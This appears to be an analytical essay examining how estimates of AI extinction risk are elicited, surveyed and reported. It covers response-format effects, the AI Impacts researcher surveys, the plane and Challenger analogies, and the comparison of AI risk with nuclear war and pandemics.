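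A better experiment would randomly assign new participants to the four combinations of format (percentage or "1 in X") and examples (shown or not). If the format alone caused the change, people giving percentages would say about 2% and people answering "1 in X" would say about 1 in 30 million, with or without examples. If the examples alone caused it, people who saw them would say about 1 in 30 million (0.0000033%) and everyone else about 1 in 50 (2%), in either format. If each contributed equally, each would divide the estimate by about 775, the square root of the 600,000-fold difference, and both untested combinations would give about 1 in 39,000.

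The researchers would need to compare the logarithms of the answers, because the effects multiply:

log X = baseline + effect of format + effect of examples + interaction

The interaction is any extra effect of using the two together. It could be large because the original examples were in the same format as the answers, which made them easy to copy. To test this, some participants could see the examples as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning. Others could see lists that end at different odds, such as 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million, to test how closely the answers follow the rarest item.

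In three similar experiments on ordinary hazards, psychologists asked people to estimate risks on scales such as "1 in X" and "X in 100,000". The scale strongly affected their estimates, and showing them other risks for comparison did not reduce this effect. The comparisons did reduce gross overestimates of rare events, but they changed estimates for more common hazards less. The format and the examples therefore probably both contributed to the fall in estimates in the extinction survey, but these experiments don't show how much each contributed.

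Examples can also make people more accurate. In the interview with Luisa Rodriguez and Harris, Karger asked Rodriguez to estimate the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing that the chance for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she reasoned that stings probably kill more people and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger said the true figure was about 1 in 50,000.

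This is only one person's answer, but it shows why examples may help more with stings than with extinction. Rodriguez knew something about how stings compare with lightning. Few people know anything that would help them compare human extinction with a newborn becoming president, so they may have little choice but to give odds on the same scale as the examples.

### Would experts change their answers too?

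By September 2024, the institute hadn't tried the 1-in-X version on experts or superforecasters. An employee discussing the survey online in a personal capacity expected the effect to be smaller for both groups. Most of the experts had already formed views on the subject, and superforecasters have more practice with probabilities than the public.

A critic replied that a much smaller effect would still matter. If the new version lowered the AI experts' median only a thousandfold, from 3% to about 1 in 33,000, people who cite that estimate as a reason to take AI risk seriously would have a much weaker argument.

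The same critic suspected that the experts had been anchored too. The tournament gave participants seven earlier estimates of AI risk as background. Four were 5%, and the experts' initial median was 6%. But the superforecasters were given the same estimates and started at 0.5%, so the list can't explain the difference between the groups unless superforecasters are much better at resisting anchors.

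The superforecasters were comfortable with small percentages. Their median for AI extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, or 1 in a million, and the AI experts' median was 0.02%. But the public also gave a tiny percentage for 2030, and its estimate for 2100 still fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000, so giving a small percentage doesn't show that someone's estimate is stable.

The avalanche study is another reason not to assume that experts are immune. Nineteen of Scotland's 24 professional avalanche forecasters took part, and their median answer for the middle danger level was 50%, the same as the public's. They gave lower answers than the public at the two lowest levels, so their experience probably helped somewhat. But they answered only in slopes out of 100, so the study doesn't show whether the format affects professionals.

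Experts' estimates would probably fall by much less than the public's, but no experiment has measured by how much. These groups gave the 3% and 0.38% figures when asked for percentages, and another method might not produce the same numbers.

### Disagreement within the groups

Format can't be the only reason forecasters differ, because tournament participants disagreed widely while using the same one. The highest superforecaster estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. Among the 29 AI experts who answered, 27 gave estimates spread fairly evenly between about 1 in 1,000 and near certainty.

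The superforecasters' disagreement is easy to miss when their answers appear as percentages. Half of them gave 0.38% or less, and those answers cluster near zero on an ordinary chart, even though some put the chance of extinction at 1 in 1,000 and others at less than 1 in a billion.

Some of the spread may come from careless errors. One participant recalled forecasters who gave an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. But differences in what people believe about AI must also matter. In a later project that Karger described, 22 people who disagreed about AI risk spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the subject. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25% and the sceptical group put it at 0.1%, and their estimates barely moved closer together.

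Their estimates for the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% and 30%, though these covered a wider set of bad outcomes, including a collapse in population and wellbeing. Much of the disagreement was therefore about when AI would become dangerous, and changing the response format would not have revealed that.

During the tournament's debates, the AI experts' median estimate of the risk of AI extinction fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap between the two groups shrank by about half in percentage points, from 5.5 to 2.6, but by only a third as a ratio, from 12 to about 8. Karger warned against making much of either change, partly because news about AI during the tournament could have affected the forecasts.

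Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views. They suggest participants may have looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, especially about distant events, where nobody was likely to check their accuracy and embarrass them. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term, and they overestimated how worried other participants were.

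The medians also depend on who took part. The experts were volunteers, and 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI extinction is common in that movement, so the experts' median of 3% shouldn't be taken as the opinion of AI researchers in general.

### Learning how to ask

The institute has since made finding better ways to elicit small probabilities a research priority, and *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* lists it among five topics for future work. In 2024 Karger described a large experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, in which some ways of asking were producing more accurate answers than others. The researchers had forecasts from only a few hundred people at that stage, and Karger cautioned that the result might not hold.

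That project uses questions with known answers, such as how likely a person is to die from lightning or a falling fridge. Karger hopes to move from these to harder questions, such as the chance that a random person will be killed by lightning 50 years from now, where past records are useful but not decisive. A method that worked well at each step would deserve more trust on the question of extinction, though researchers would still have to assume it works for an event with no precedent.

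The tournament's short-term questions have been less helpful. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions with answers known by mid-2025, and finds that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Among the experts, accuracy on these questions was not meaningfully related to forecasts of long-term risk. More accurate members of the public tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk, so some of the public's high percentages may have come from people who are poor at forecasting generally.

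More of the tournament's questions will have answers by 2030. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute says it will then examine whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on long-term risks. But even a perfect record on such questions couldn't show that someone can tell 1 in 30,000 from 1 in 30 million. If a forecaster gave each of 1,000 unrelated events a 1 in 30 million chance, and the true chance of each was 1 in 30,000, there would still be a 97% probability that none happened.

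## The claim that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction

Campaigners who cite a probability of human extinction from AI usually quote AI researchers, who might be expected to know more about the risk than the public. In "The AI Dilemma", a 2023 talk, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit, said that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that humans will go extinct through failing to control AI. They compared this to boarding a plane when half the engineers who built it say there is a 10% chance that "everybody goes down", according to a transcript published by The Singju Post.

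Raskin repeated the comparison in an NBC interview, transcribed in *Video Link*. The presenter, Lester Holt, had just described the evidence differently, saying that nearly half of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction". The two versions come from different questions in the same survey.

### The 2022 survey

For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the California research group AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. It received 738 responses, some of them partial, for a response rate of 17%. To keep the survey short, it gave each person a random selection of the questions.

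Holt's version matches a question about long-run effects. Respondents had to assume that machines would eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100% among five outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5%, and 48% of respondents gave it at least 10%.

The talk's version matches a question about the chance that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, so at least half of the respondents answered 10% or higher. But only 162 people answered this question, and the talk left out disempowerment.

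AI Impacts chose the 162 at random from its respondents, so a share near 50% would usually fall within about 8 percentage points of the share among all respondents. A bigger uncertainty is whether the 17% who responded think like those who didn't.

### The 2023 survey

AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023 with authors from six publication venues instead of two, and 2,778 people took part, about 15% of those contacted. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report both rounds:

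| Question | Answers in 2022 | Median in 2022 | Answers in 2023 | Median in 2023 | Gave at least 10% in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming machines surpass humans at every task | 559 | 5% | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 149 | 5% | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 162 | 10% | 661 | 10% | 51% |
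| AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | Not asked | – | 655 | 5% | 41% |

(One passage in the paper says that these shares gave "greater than" 10%. That can't be right for the control question, because if 51% had answered above 10%, the median would have been above 10% too.)

The larger survey supports the talk's claim as a description of how respondents answered one question, the one that drew the highest estimates. Someone who preferred a lower figure could truthfully say that 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, or that the typical researcher put the chance at 5%.

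In both years, the median answer to the control question was twice as high as the median for extinction from AI in general. But extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, because it is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. AI Impacts suggests that the gap could be chance, since different people answered the two questions, or that a specific scenario may have seemed more plausible than a general one.

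The gap is also smaller than the medians suggest. In 2023, 47% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10% on the general question and 51% did on the control question, a difference that could be due to chance. Because many people answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, a few more people answering 10% instead of 5% can double the median.

### Later figures

AI Impacts ran another round of its survey in 2024, and *FAQ* (Grace, 2025) described the results as "coming soon". *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that in a different survey, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. They could favour that policy for reasons other than extinction.

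The 10% figure was in the news again in September 2026, when CBS News published *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, which reported one person's estimate. A reader who remembers the older claim could easily take the two as independent measurements of the same quantity.

Estimates also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard University event, using a version of AI Impacts' general question. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, and the mean was 50.5%, compared with a mean of 16.2% among researchers in 2023. The paper attributes the gap partly to the audience having chosen to attend, and partly to changes in the question and two years of progress in AI.

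### Testing the plane comparison

The comparison with a plane is persuasive because almost everyone would refuse to board. As an argument about AI, it needs four premises:

1. The experts know the odds.
2. The odds are 10%.
3. The outcomes are comparable.
4. People can decline to board.

Aviation experts know the odds of a crash from counting accidents and flights. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2024) roughly estimates one serious accident per 10 million flights, based on 100,000 commercial flights a day and an assumed three serious accidents a year. A plane with a 10% chance of crashing would be a million times as dangerous. If every flight carried that risk, 10,000 planes would crash each day. An engineer who gave such a warning would presumably have found a specific defect.

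AI researchers have no comparable record to consult. Grace and colleagues asked them for their "current best guesses" and acknowledge that the respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting. Their answers on other subjects were inconsistent. In 2023 they gave machines a 50% chance of being able to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation only by 2116, although the two milestones are nearly the same. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that many AI experts have had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. Their opinions are still evidence, but much weaker evidence than an engineer's report on a plane.

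If half of the engineers say the odds are at least 10%, that doesn't make the odds 10%, because the other half say less, and the comparison leaves out how much less. This omission doesn't necessarily exaggerate the danger. A passenger who trusted every researcher equally would use the mean, which was 16.2% on the general question in 2023. But a few very high answers can raise a mean considerably, and a passenger might reasonably trust those less.

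The risks also cover different periods, since a flight takes hours and the control question has no deadline. The question about the next 100 years had a median of 5%, which is about 1 in 1,950 each year if the risk is spread evenly. Using Price's figure, someone who took a commercial flight every day for a century would have about a 0.4% chance of a serious accident. Allowing for time makes the plane comparison less dramatic, but the researchers' median is still about 14 times this flyer's risk.

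A crash kills the people on board, while extinction kills everyone, so in this respect the comparison understates what is at stake. But the survey also asked about permanent disempowerment, which people might survive. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists the inclusion of disempowerment among the survey's main limitations. Some respondents wrote about outcomes other than extinction, and it isn't clear how much of the probability they gave was for extinction itself. The talk's claim that "humans go extinct" is therefore stronger than the survey supports.

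**Passengers can decline to board a plane.** They will then be safe, and usually lose only the price of a ticket. Nobody can avoid the effects of advanced AI by refusing to use it. Harris and Raskin recognise this when they say that "we are rapidly onboarding people onto this plane". Governments and companies might be able to stop developing AI together, but they would give up its benefits, and 68% of respondents in 2023 thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

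Unlike engineers trying to stop a flight, most of the researchers didn't favor slowing down. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 what rate of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 39% faster progress. Still, 70% wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more. Sandle's report suggests that more researchers may now want to slow down, but the two surveys asked different questions, so they don't establish a trend.

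### Price's argument from the Challenger disaster

Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. This argument for taking the risk seriously doesn't depend on the 10% being accurate.

The main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied parts of the booster rockets, had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. The day before the launch, Roger Boisjoly and four colleagues argued for hours that launching was too dangerous. Thiokol's managers first recommended a delay, but NASA officials objected and the managers overruled their engineers. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate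 the disaster, found that NASA's engineers estimated the risk at about 1 in 100.

Price argues that people who dismiss a warning about extinction should therefore have to meet a higher standard of proof than people who raise it. Criminal courts similarly demand more of the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so harmful. Price criticizes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". In Price's view, someone who says the danger isn't worth discussing needs good grounds for thinking it is extremely unlikely, not merely less likely than 10%.

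The principle has an obvious difficulty, which a simple formula makes clear. Suppose a precaution costs *c* and would prevent a harm *H* that has probability *p*. The precaution is worthwhile if

*p* × *H* > *c*, or *p* > *c* ÷ *H*

As *H* grows, the required probability falls towards zero. If a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing seven astronauts justifies delaying a launch, the same rule would justify an equally costly delay for about a 1 in a trillion chance of losing eight billion people. Someone could then block almost any activity by inventing a terrible enough consequence. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", after a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger persuades a victim to hand over a wallet by promising an unimaginably large reward.

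Price accepts that this objection is reasonable in general, and says any practical answer will have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern. But Price considers the objection irrelevant to AI because the probabilities experts give are "very far from tiny".

Price's source for this claim is weak. It is a 2021 survey of people who work on long-term AI issues, and *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey* reports that 44 of about 117 replied. People choose that work partly because they think the risk is serious. The AI Impacts surveys would have been better evidence because most of their respondents don't specialise in AI safety. In the 2023 survey, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

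Price's answer therefore depends on whether people mean the percentages they give. Price suggests aviation's risk of 1 in 10 million as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI. One of the public's median estimates of the risk of extinction from AI, 2%, is 200,000 times that limit, but the other, 1 in 30 million, is below it. If researchers' answers were equally unstable, Pascal's mugging would become relevant again.

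Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a reason to distrust very low estimates. When an expert calculates the probability of a catastrophe, the result holds only if the expert's argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall chance is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Allowing for flawed arguments in this way hardly changes an estimate of 10%. It matters a great deal for the quarter of respondents in 2022 who gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of zero, because they would have to be certain that their reasoning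 was right.

This reasoning supports Price's standard of proof, but it can't supply a reliable number for AI. Someone whose argument gives a 1 in 30 million chance of extinction might allow a 1% chance that the argument is wrong, and a 1% chance of extinction if it is. The total would be about 1 in 10,000, and almost all of it would come from the two guesses of 1%.

The *Challenger* example has limits too. The engineers had identified a specific part and the conditions in which it would fail, and were asking for a delay. Price acknowledges that their expertise was unusually clear-cut. People also remember this warning because it proved right, and mostly forget engineers' false alarms. Price's argument gives a strong reason to investigate AI risk and spend money on reducing it, but it doesn't show that the chance is 10% or that society should refuse to go ahead with AI.

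### Whether asking for a number produces one

Some AI researchers think the survey partly created the beliefs it reported. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says that many of the questions are written from an "AI-doomer" perspective. He declined to take part and doubts that most respondents analyzed the risk carefully. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

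Dietterich particularly objects to questions that told people to assume machines would surpass humans at everything. This objection applies to the question Holt cited, but not to the control question behind the talk. The assumption also doesn't seem to have inflated the answers, since the question that included it had the smallest share of people giving at least 10% in 2023.

People who think extinction very unlikely may write "5%" because it is a small percentage. This is plausible because the public gave much lower answers when asked in a 1-in-X format after a list of rare events. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies in the *FAQ* that people who thought the chance was one in a million could have written 0% or 1%, and that it is hard to see how they would get to 5%. She adds that many respondents gave answers well above 10%, which can't all be clumsy ways of writing tiny numbers.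 She also says that people who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of people who hadn't.

The last reply is the most convincing because it suggests that reflection doesn't usually make the estimates fall sharply. The reply about rounding is weaker, since rounding can't explain the public's 2% either, and that figure still fell sharply in the 1-in-X format. Until someone tries that format on AI researchers, the surveys are better evidence that many researchers won't rule out extinction than that any particular percentage is right.

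People who fear AI may also have been more likely to respond. If 15% of those invited responded, and 51% of them put the chance at 10% or more, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 8% to 93%. Grace gives good reasons to doubt such extremes. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", AI Impacts paid people $50, and about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. The median was also 5% among people who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines, and they are unlikely to have taken part because they feared extinction.

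### What researchers say worries them most

For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London asked an open question to avoid suggesting an answer: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted the 3,718 written replies into categories and placed 3.4% under existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%).

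The 3.4% counts only replies about existential risk. Alignment and control, meaning whether AI will act on human values and stay under human control, came up in 4.0% of replies, and disempowerment came up in 1.0%. AI Impacts' control question covers all three subjects. Together they make up at most 8.4% of replies, since one reply could fall into several categories. That is still a small minority, but no single worry was common. Existential risk ranked 16th of about 50 categories, ahead of energy and resource use (1.4%) and the environment (1.3%).

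The UCL survey has a larger sample than AI Impacts' but a lower response rate. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 authors in mid-2024 and didn't pay participants. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. About 5.3% finished it, and the final analysis includes 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited.

The two surveys can both be right, because one measures how likely researchers think extinction is and the other, in which only 3% named extinction, measures what worries them most. Suppose 100 researchers all put the chance of extinction at 10%, but 97 of them worry most about misinformation because they already see it happening, and the other three worry most about extinction. Only 3% would then name extinction, even though everyone gave it a 10% chance. A researcher could also put the chance at 1% and still name extinction, because it would be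 so much worse than anything else.

The 2023 AI Impacts survey shows the same pattern within one group of respondents. Asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next 30 years, 86% said false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, a larger share than for any other scenario. Yet the group's median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording.

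O'Donovan and colleagues criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as forecasters, which they say hides how uncertain and divided researchers are. A single median does hide this, although Grace and colleagues also published the range of answers. But O'Donovan and colleagues read too much into the 3% when they take it as a sign that researchers see AI as "normal technology" instead of a potential superintelligence. The question allowed only one worry, so it didn't measure how seriously respondents took the others. In the same survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, and only 24% disagreed.

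### What the median leaves out

"Half of researchers say at least 10%" is consistent with very different sets of opinions. If half of a group say 0% and the other half say 10%, the average is 5%. If half say 9% and the other half say 50%, the average is 29.5%. The wording of the plane comparison would be the same for both groups.

The actual answers to the question about extremely bad outcomes can be given in full almost as briefly:

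| Survey | Lower answers | Middle answers | Higher answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 25% said zero | 27% said more than zero but less than 10% | 48% said 10% or more |
| 2023 | 42% said less than 5% | 20% said at least 5% but less than 10% | 38% said 10% or more |

A single number also leaves out the uncertainty within each person's answer. In 2023, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, so dividing researchers into optimists and "doomers" would misdescribe most of them. Of those who thought good outcomes more likely overall, 48% still gave extremely bad ones at least a 5% chance, and 59% of those who thought bad outcomes more likely gave extremely good ones at least 5%.

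Scientific American reported that headlines about the 2023 results said researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The same survey could have produced the headline "half of researchers see at least a 10% chance", and both versions make a divided field sound as if it agreed on a number. A better headline for the 2022 results would be "A quarter of AI researchers surveyed see no chance of disaster from advanced AI, but nearly half see at least 10%". The article's first paragraph could then explain that "disaster" means an extremely bad long-run outcome such as extinction, that the question assumed machines would surpass humans at every task, and that 17% of the researchers contacted responded.

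## AI risk compared with pandemics and nuclear war

In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers, executives and public figures signed the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence published by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. They called for the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", and named pandemics and nuclear war as examples. The statement gave no odds for any of these risks. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

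### What the sentence claims

Someone who compares AI with nuclear war could mean that the two would be equally bad, that they are equally likely, that they deserve equal priority, or that similar policies would reduce them. The sentence commits its signatories to very little of this:

| Possible claim | What the signatories agreed to |
|---|---|
| Equal severity | AI risk is "societal-scale", like the other two |
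| Equal probability | Nothing |
| Equal priority | AI risk should be a global priority too, though not necessarily an equal one |
| Similar remedy | Nothing, except that the world should reduce the risk |

The risks being compared also differ in severity. The sentence puts *extinction* from AI next to pandemics and nuclear wars of any size, which includes pandemics like COVID-19, which killed well under 1% of the world's population.

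Two risks can deserve equal priority without being equally likely. Suppose the chance of extinction this century is 1% from AI and 0.1% from nuclear war. If a billion dollars could remove either a hundredth of the AI risk or a tenth of the nuclear risk, either use would lower the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points.

Some journalists nevertheless took the sentence to be about the size of the risk, as in Engadget's headline *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war*. USA Today's *AI poses risk of extinction, tech leaders warn in open letter* told readers that AI might be "as high a risk" to humanity's survival as nuclear war or pandemics like COVID-19. A pandemic like COVID-19 has practically no chance of killing everyone, so the second comparison, taken literally, implies that the risk of extinction from AI is very low. The journalists weren't solely to blame, because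 the headline of Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", also goes further than the sentence.

The sentence was vague partly by design. HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter* reports that the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told the New York Times that a short statement could unite experts who disagreed on specifics. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who put it at 50% could both sign. The list of names is therefore good evidence that prominent researchers take the risk seriously, but it gives almost no information about how large they think the risk is.

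### Where the nuclear comparison holds

Hendrycks defended the comparison in the press release by arguing that people should now have the conversations nuclear scientists had before anyone built an atomic bomb. This is partly a response to critics who call the danger speculative. Price quotes a Washington Post article that described extinction from AI as "a purely hypothetical risk". The atomic bomb was also hypothetical until 1945, but physicists had a working reactor by the end of 1942 and understood the chain reaction that would make a bomb explode. AI researchers have no comparably precise theory that predicts whether or how a system would cause extinction.

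The comparison is strongest as an argument for international negotiation. Nuclear weapons and uncontrollable AI systems could both harm countries that had no part in building them. Governments also fear that a rival will get ahead if they hold back, which makes it hard for any of them to slow down alone.

Hendrycks added that the world had "successfully cooperated" to reduce the risks of nuclear war and that AI needs the same level of effort. This is a claim about effort, so it doesn't imply that AI needs the same treaties. The success is also hard to verify. If the chance of a nuclear war had been 1% every year since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would be

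0.99^77 ≈ 46%

Cooperation may well have helped prevent nuclear war, but even with a fairly alarming level of risk, the world would have avoided one nearly half the time.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. A nuclear weapon does its damage when people launch it, deliberately or by mistake, while many of the people who fear extinction from AI have in mind systems that act against their builders' wishes. The comparison better fits the deliberate misuse of AI, which is the more common concern among Americans. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so.

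Controlling AI would also differ from controlling nuclear weapons. A nuclear bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which are difficult to produce and which inspectors can look for. Anyone who obtains a trained AI model can copy it like any other file. Training the most capable models takes large data centres full of specialised chips, which inspectors could look for, but they would have less to find once training had finished. Governments would also give up much more by restricting AI, because companies and individuals use it every day, while nuclear weapons have almost no civilian use.

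Pandemics are a better comparison than nuclear war for how a danger might spread, since viruses and software can both copy themselves far from where they started. Hendrycks used pandemics to make a different point, that the public wasn't paying attention to them before COVID-19. That is a good reason to prepare for dangers the public hasn't noticed, but it doesn't show how likely any particular danger is.

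Some critics reject the statement's premise and would object to any benchmark for extinction risk. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued in Scientific American in 2023 that AI policy should rest on relevant research, and that too much of what is presented as research comes from companies and is full of hype. They wanted attention on the harm AI already does. If they are right that extinction is a distraction, it shouldn't be a global priority, and the nuclear comparison fails even on its most modest reading.

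### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested for such distraction in three experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the style consistent.

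The extinction headlines modestly raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such disasters, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, although the second increase could be due to chance once the researchers allowed for the number of tests they had run.

One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the *impact* of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed significance after the same adjustment (*p* = 0.051). In the third and largest experiment, the rating rose by 0.11 points instead, and the margin of error makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. The experiments are therefore good evidence against a large distraction effect.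 The title is a little too confident, but in the text Hoes and Gilardi more carefully report no *consistent* evidence of distraction.

These were also individuals' reactions to a handful of headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result leaves open the effects on research funding and regulators' attention. Newspapers have limited space and regulators have limited staff, so extinction could displace other subjects in news coverage and regulation even if every reader kept worrying about both.

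Hoes and Gilardi compared different subjects rather than different benchmarks for the same subject, so their experiments can't show the effect of mentioning nuclear war. A direct test would show some people the Center's full sentence and others a version that ends at "global priority", then ask both groups how likely they think extinction from AI is and how bad it would be.

### An evening at Harvard

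About 70% of 1,001 American voters surveyed in July 2023 agreed with the Center's sentence, as did about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* includes both figures. For that paper, Greg Kestin and Nate Soares put the same question to the audience at a Harvard talk in March 2026, and 93% agreed before the talk and 96% afterwards.

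Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then led a conversation of about 35 minutes that included counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the survey both before and after.

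The survey also used AI Impacts' general question about extinction or similar disempowerment, but added the assumption that companies could develop AI largely unimpeded. People chose from seven ranges. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which the paper summarises as a rise from 50% to 70%. That makes the change look larger than it was. The mean, calculated from the middle of each range, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people chose the same range both times. As in the surveys of AI researchers, a few changed answers near the middle can move the median a long way.

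People who choose to spend an evening on a book with that title are not typical of the public, or even of Harvard. Half of those present didn't complete both surveys, and people who disliked the talk may have been less willing to answer a second time. There was also no control group, so even the change within this audience is hard to interpret. Some people may have given higher answers because they had just heard a persuasive speaker and could guess what the speaker hoped for, and others may have reconsidered because they had to answer twice. A comparison group that heard an unrelated talk would have helped to separate these effects from the effect of the arguments.

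People who knew a little about the subject changed their estimates most. Nine of these 15 people raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Because the groups are so small, this difference is more a reason to run a larger study than a finding.

### How much worse extinction seems

A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, so comparing it with extinction requires judging how much their survival matters. Philosophers who care about future generations think it matters enormously. If a disaster killed 7.9 billion of the world's eight billion people, the remaining 100 million could rebuild, and humanity might continue for millions of years. A disaster that killed everyone would also prevent those future generations from existing.

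Most people don't seem to think this way unprompted. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) studied 2,507 people from the British public, the American public and British students. Participants thought human extinction needs to be prevented, but they did not see it as uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that nearly wiped out humanity but allowed it to recover. More participants saw extinction as uniquely bad when asked about an animal species, perhaps because people then think more about the species than the individual deaths.

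Hoes and Gilardi's participants rated the impact of existential risks, if they occurred, about the same as that of immediate harms such as misinformation. The ten-point scale partly explains this, since someone who rates misinformation an 8 can rate the end of humanity only two points higher. But the result also fits the experiments in which fear stopped rising after about 100 deaths.

To readers who think mainly of the people who would die, extinction from AI is therefore about as bad as a near-total nuclear war. Readers who count future generations would consider extinction far worse, so to them the nuclear comparison greatly understates the harm.

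### Dividing money between risks

Calling several dangers priorities doesn't settle how much to spend on each. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (*People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, 2025) asked people to imagine running an organisation with $100 million to divide among efforts to reduce three independent extinction risks. Participants saw how likely each disaster was and how much the money could reduce that likelihood. The final sample was 2,072 people who passed an attention check.

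The problem is unusual because humanity has to survive every risk, so the chances of survival multiply:

overall survival = (*s*₁ + *a*₁*v*₁) × (*s*₂ + *a*₂*v*₂) × (*s*₃ + *a*₃*v*₃)

Here *s* is the chance of surviving a risk if nothing is spent on it, *v* is the amount spent on it, and *a* is how much each dollar raises that chance. The best plan favours risks with a low ratio of *s* to *a*, which are both dangerous and cheap to reduce.

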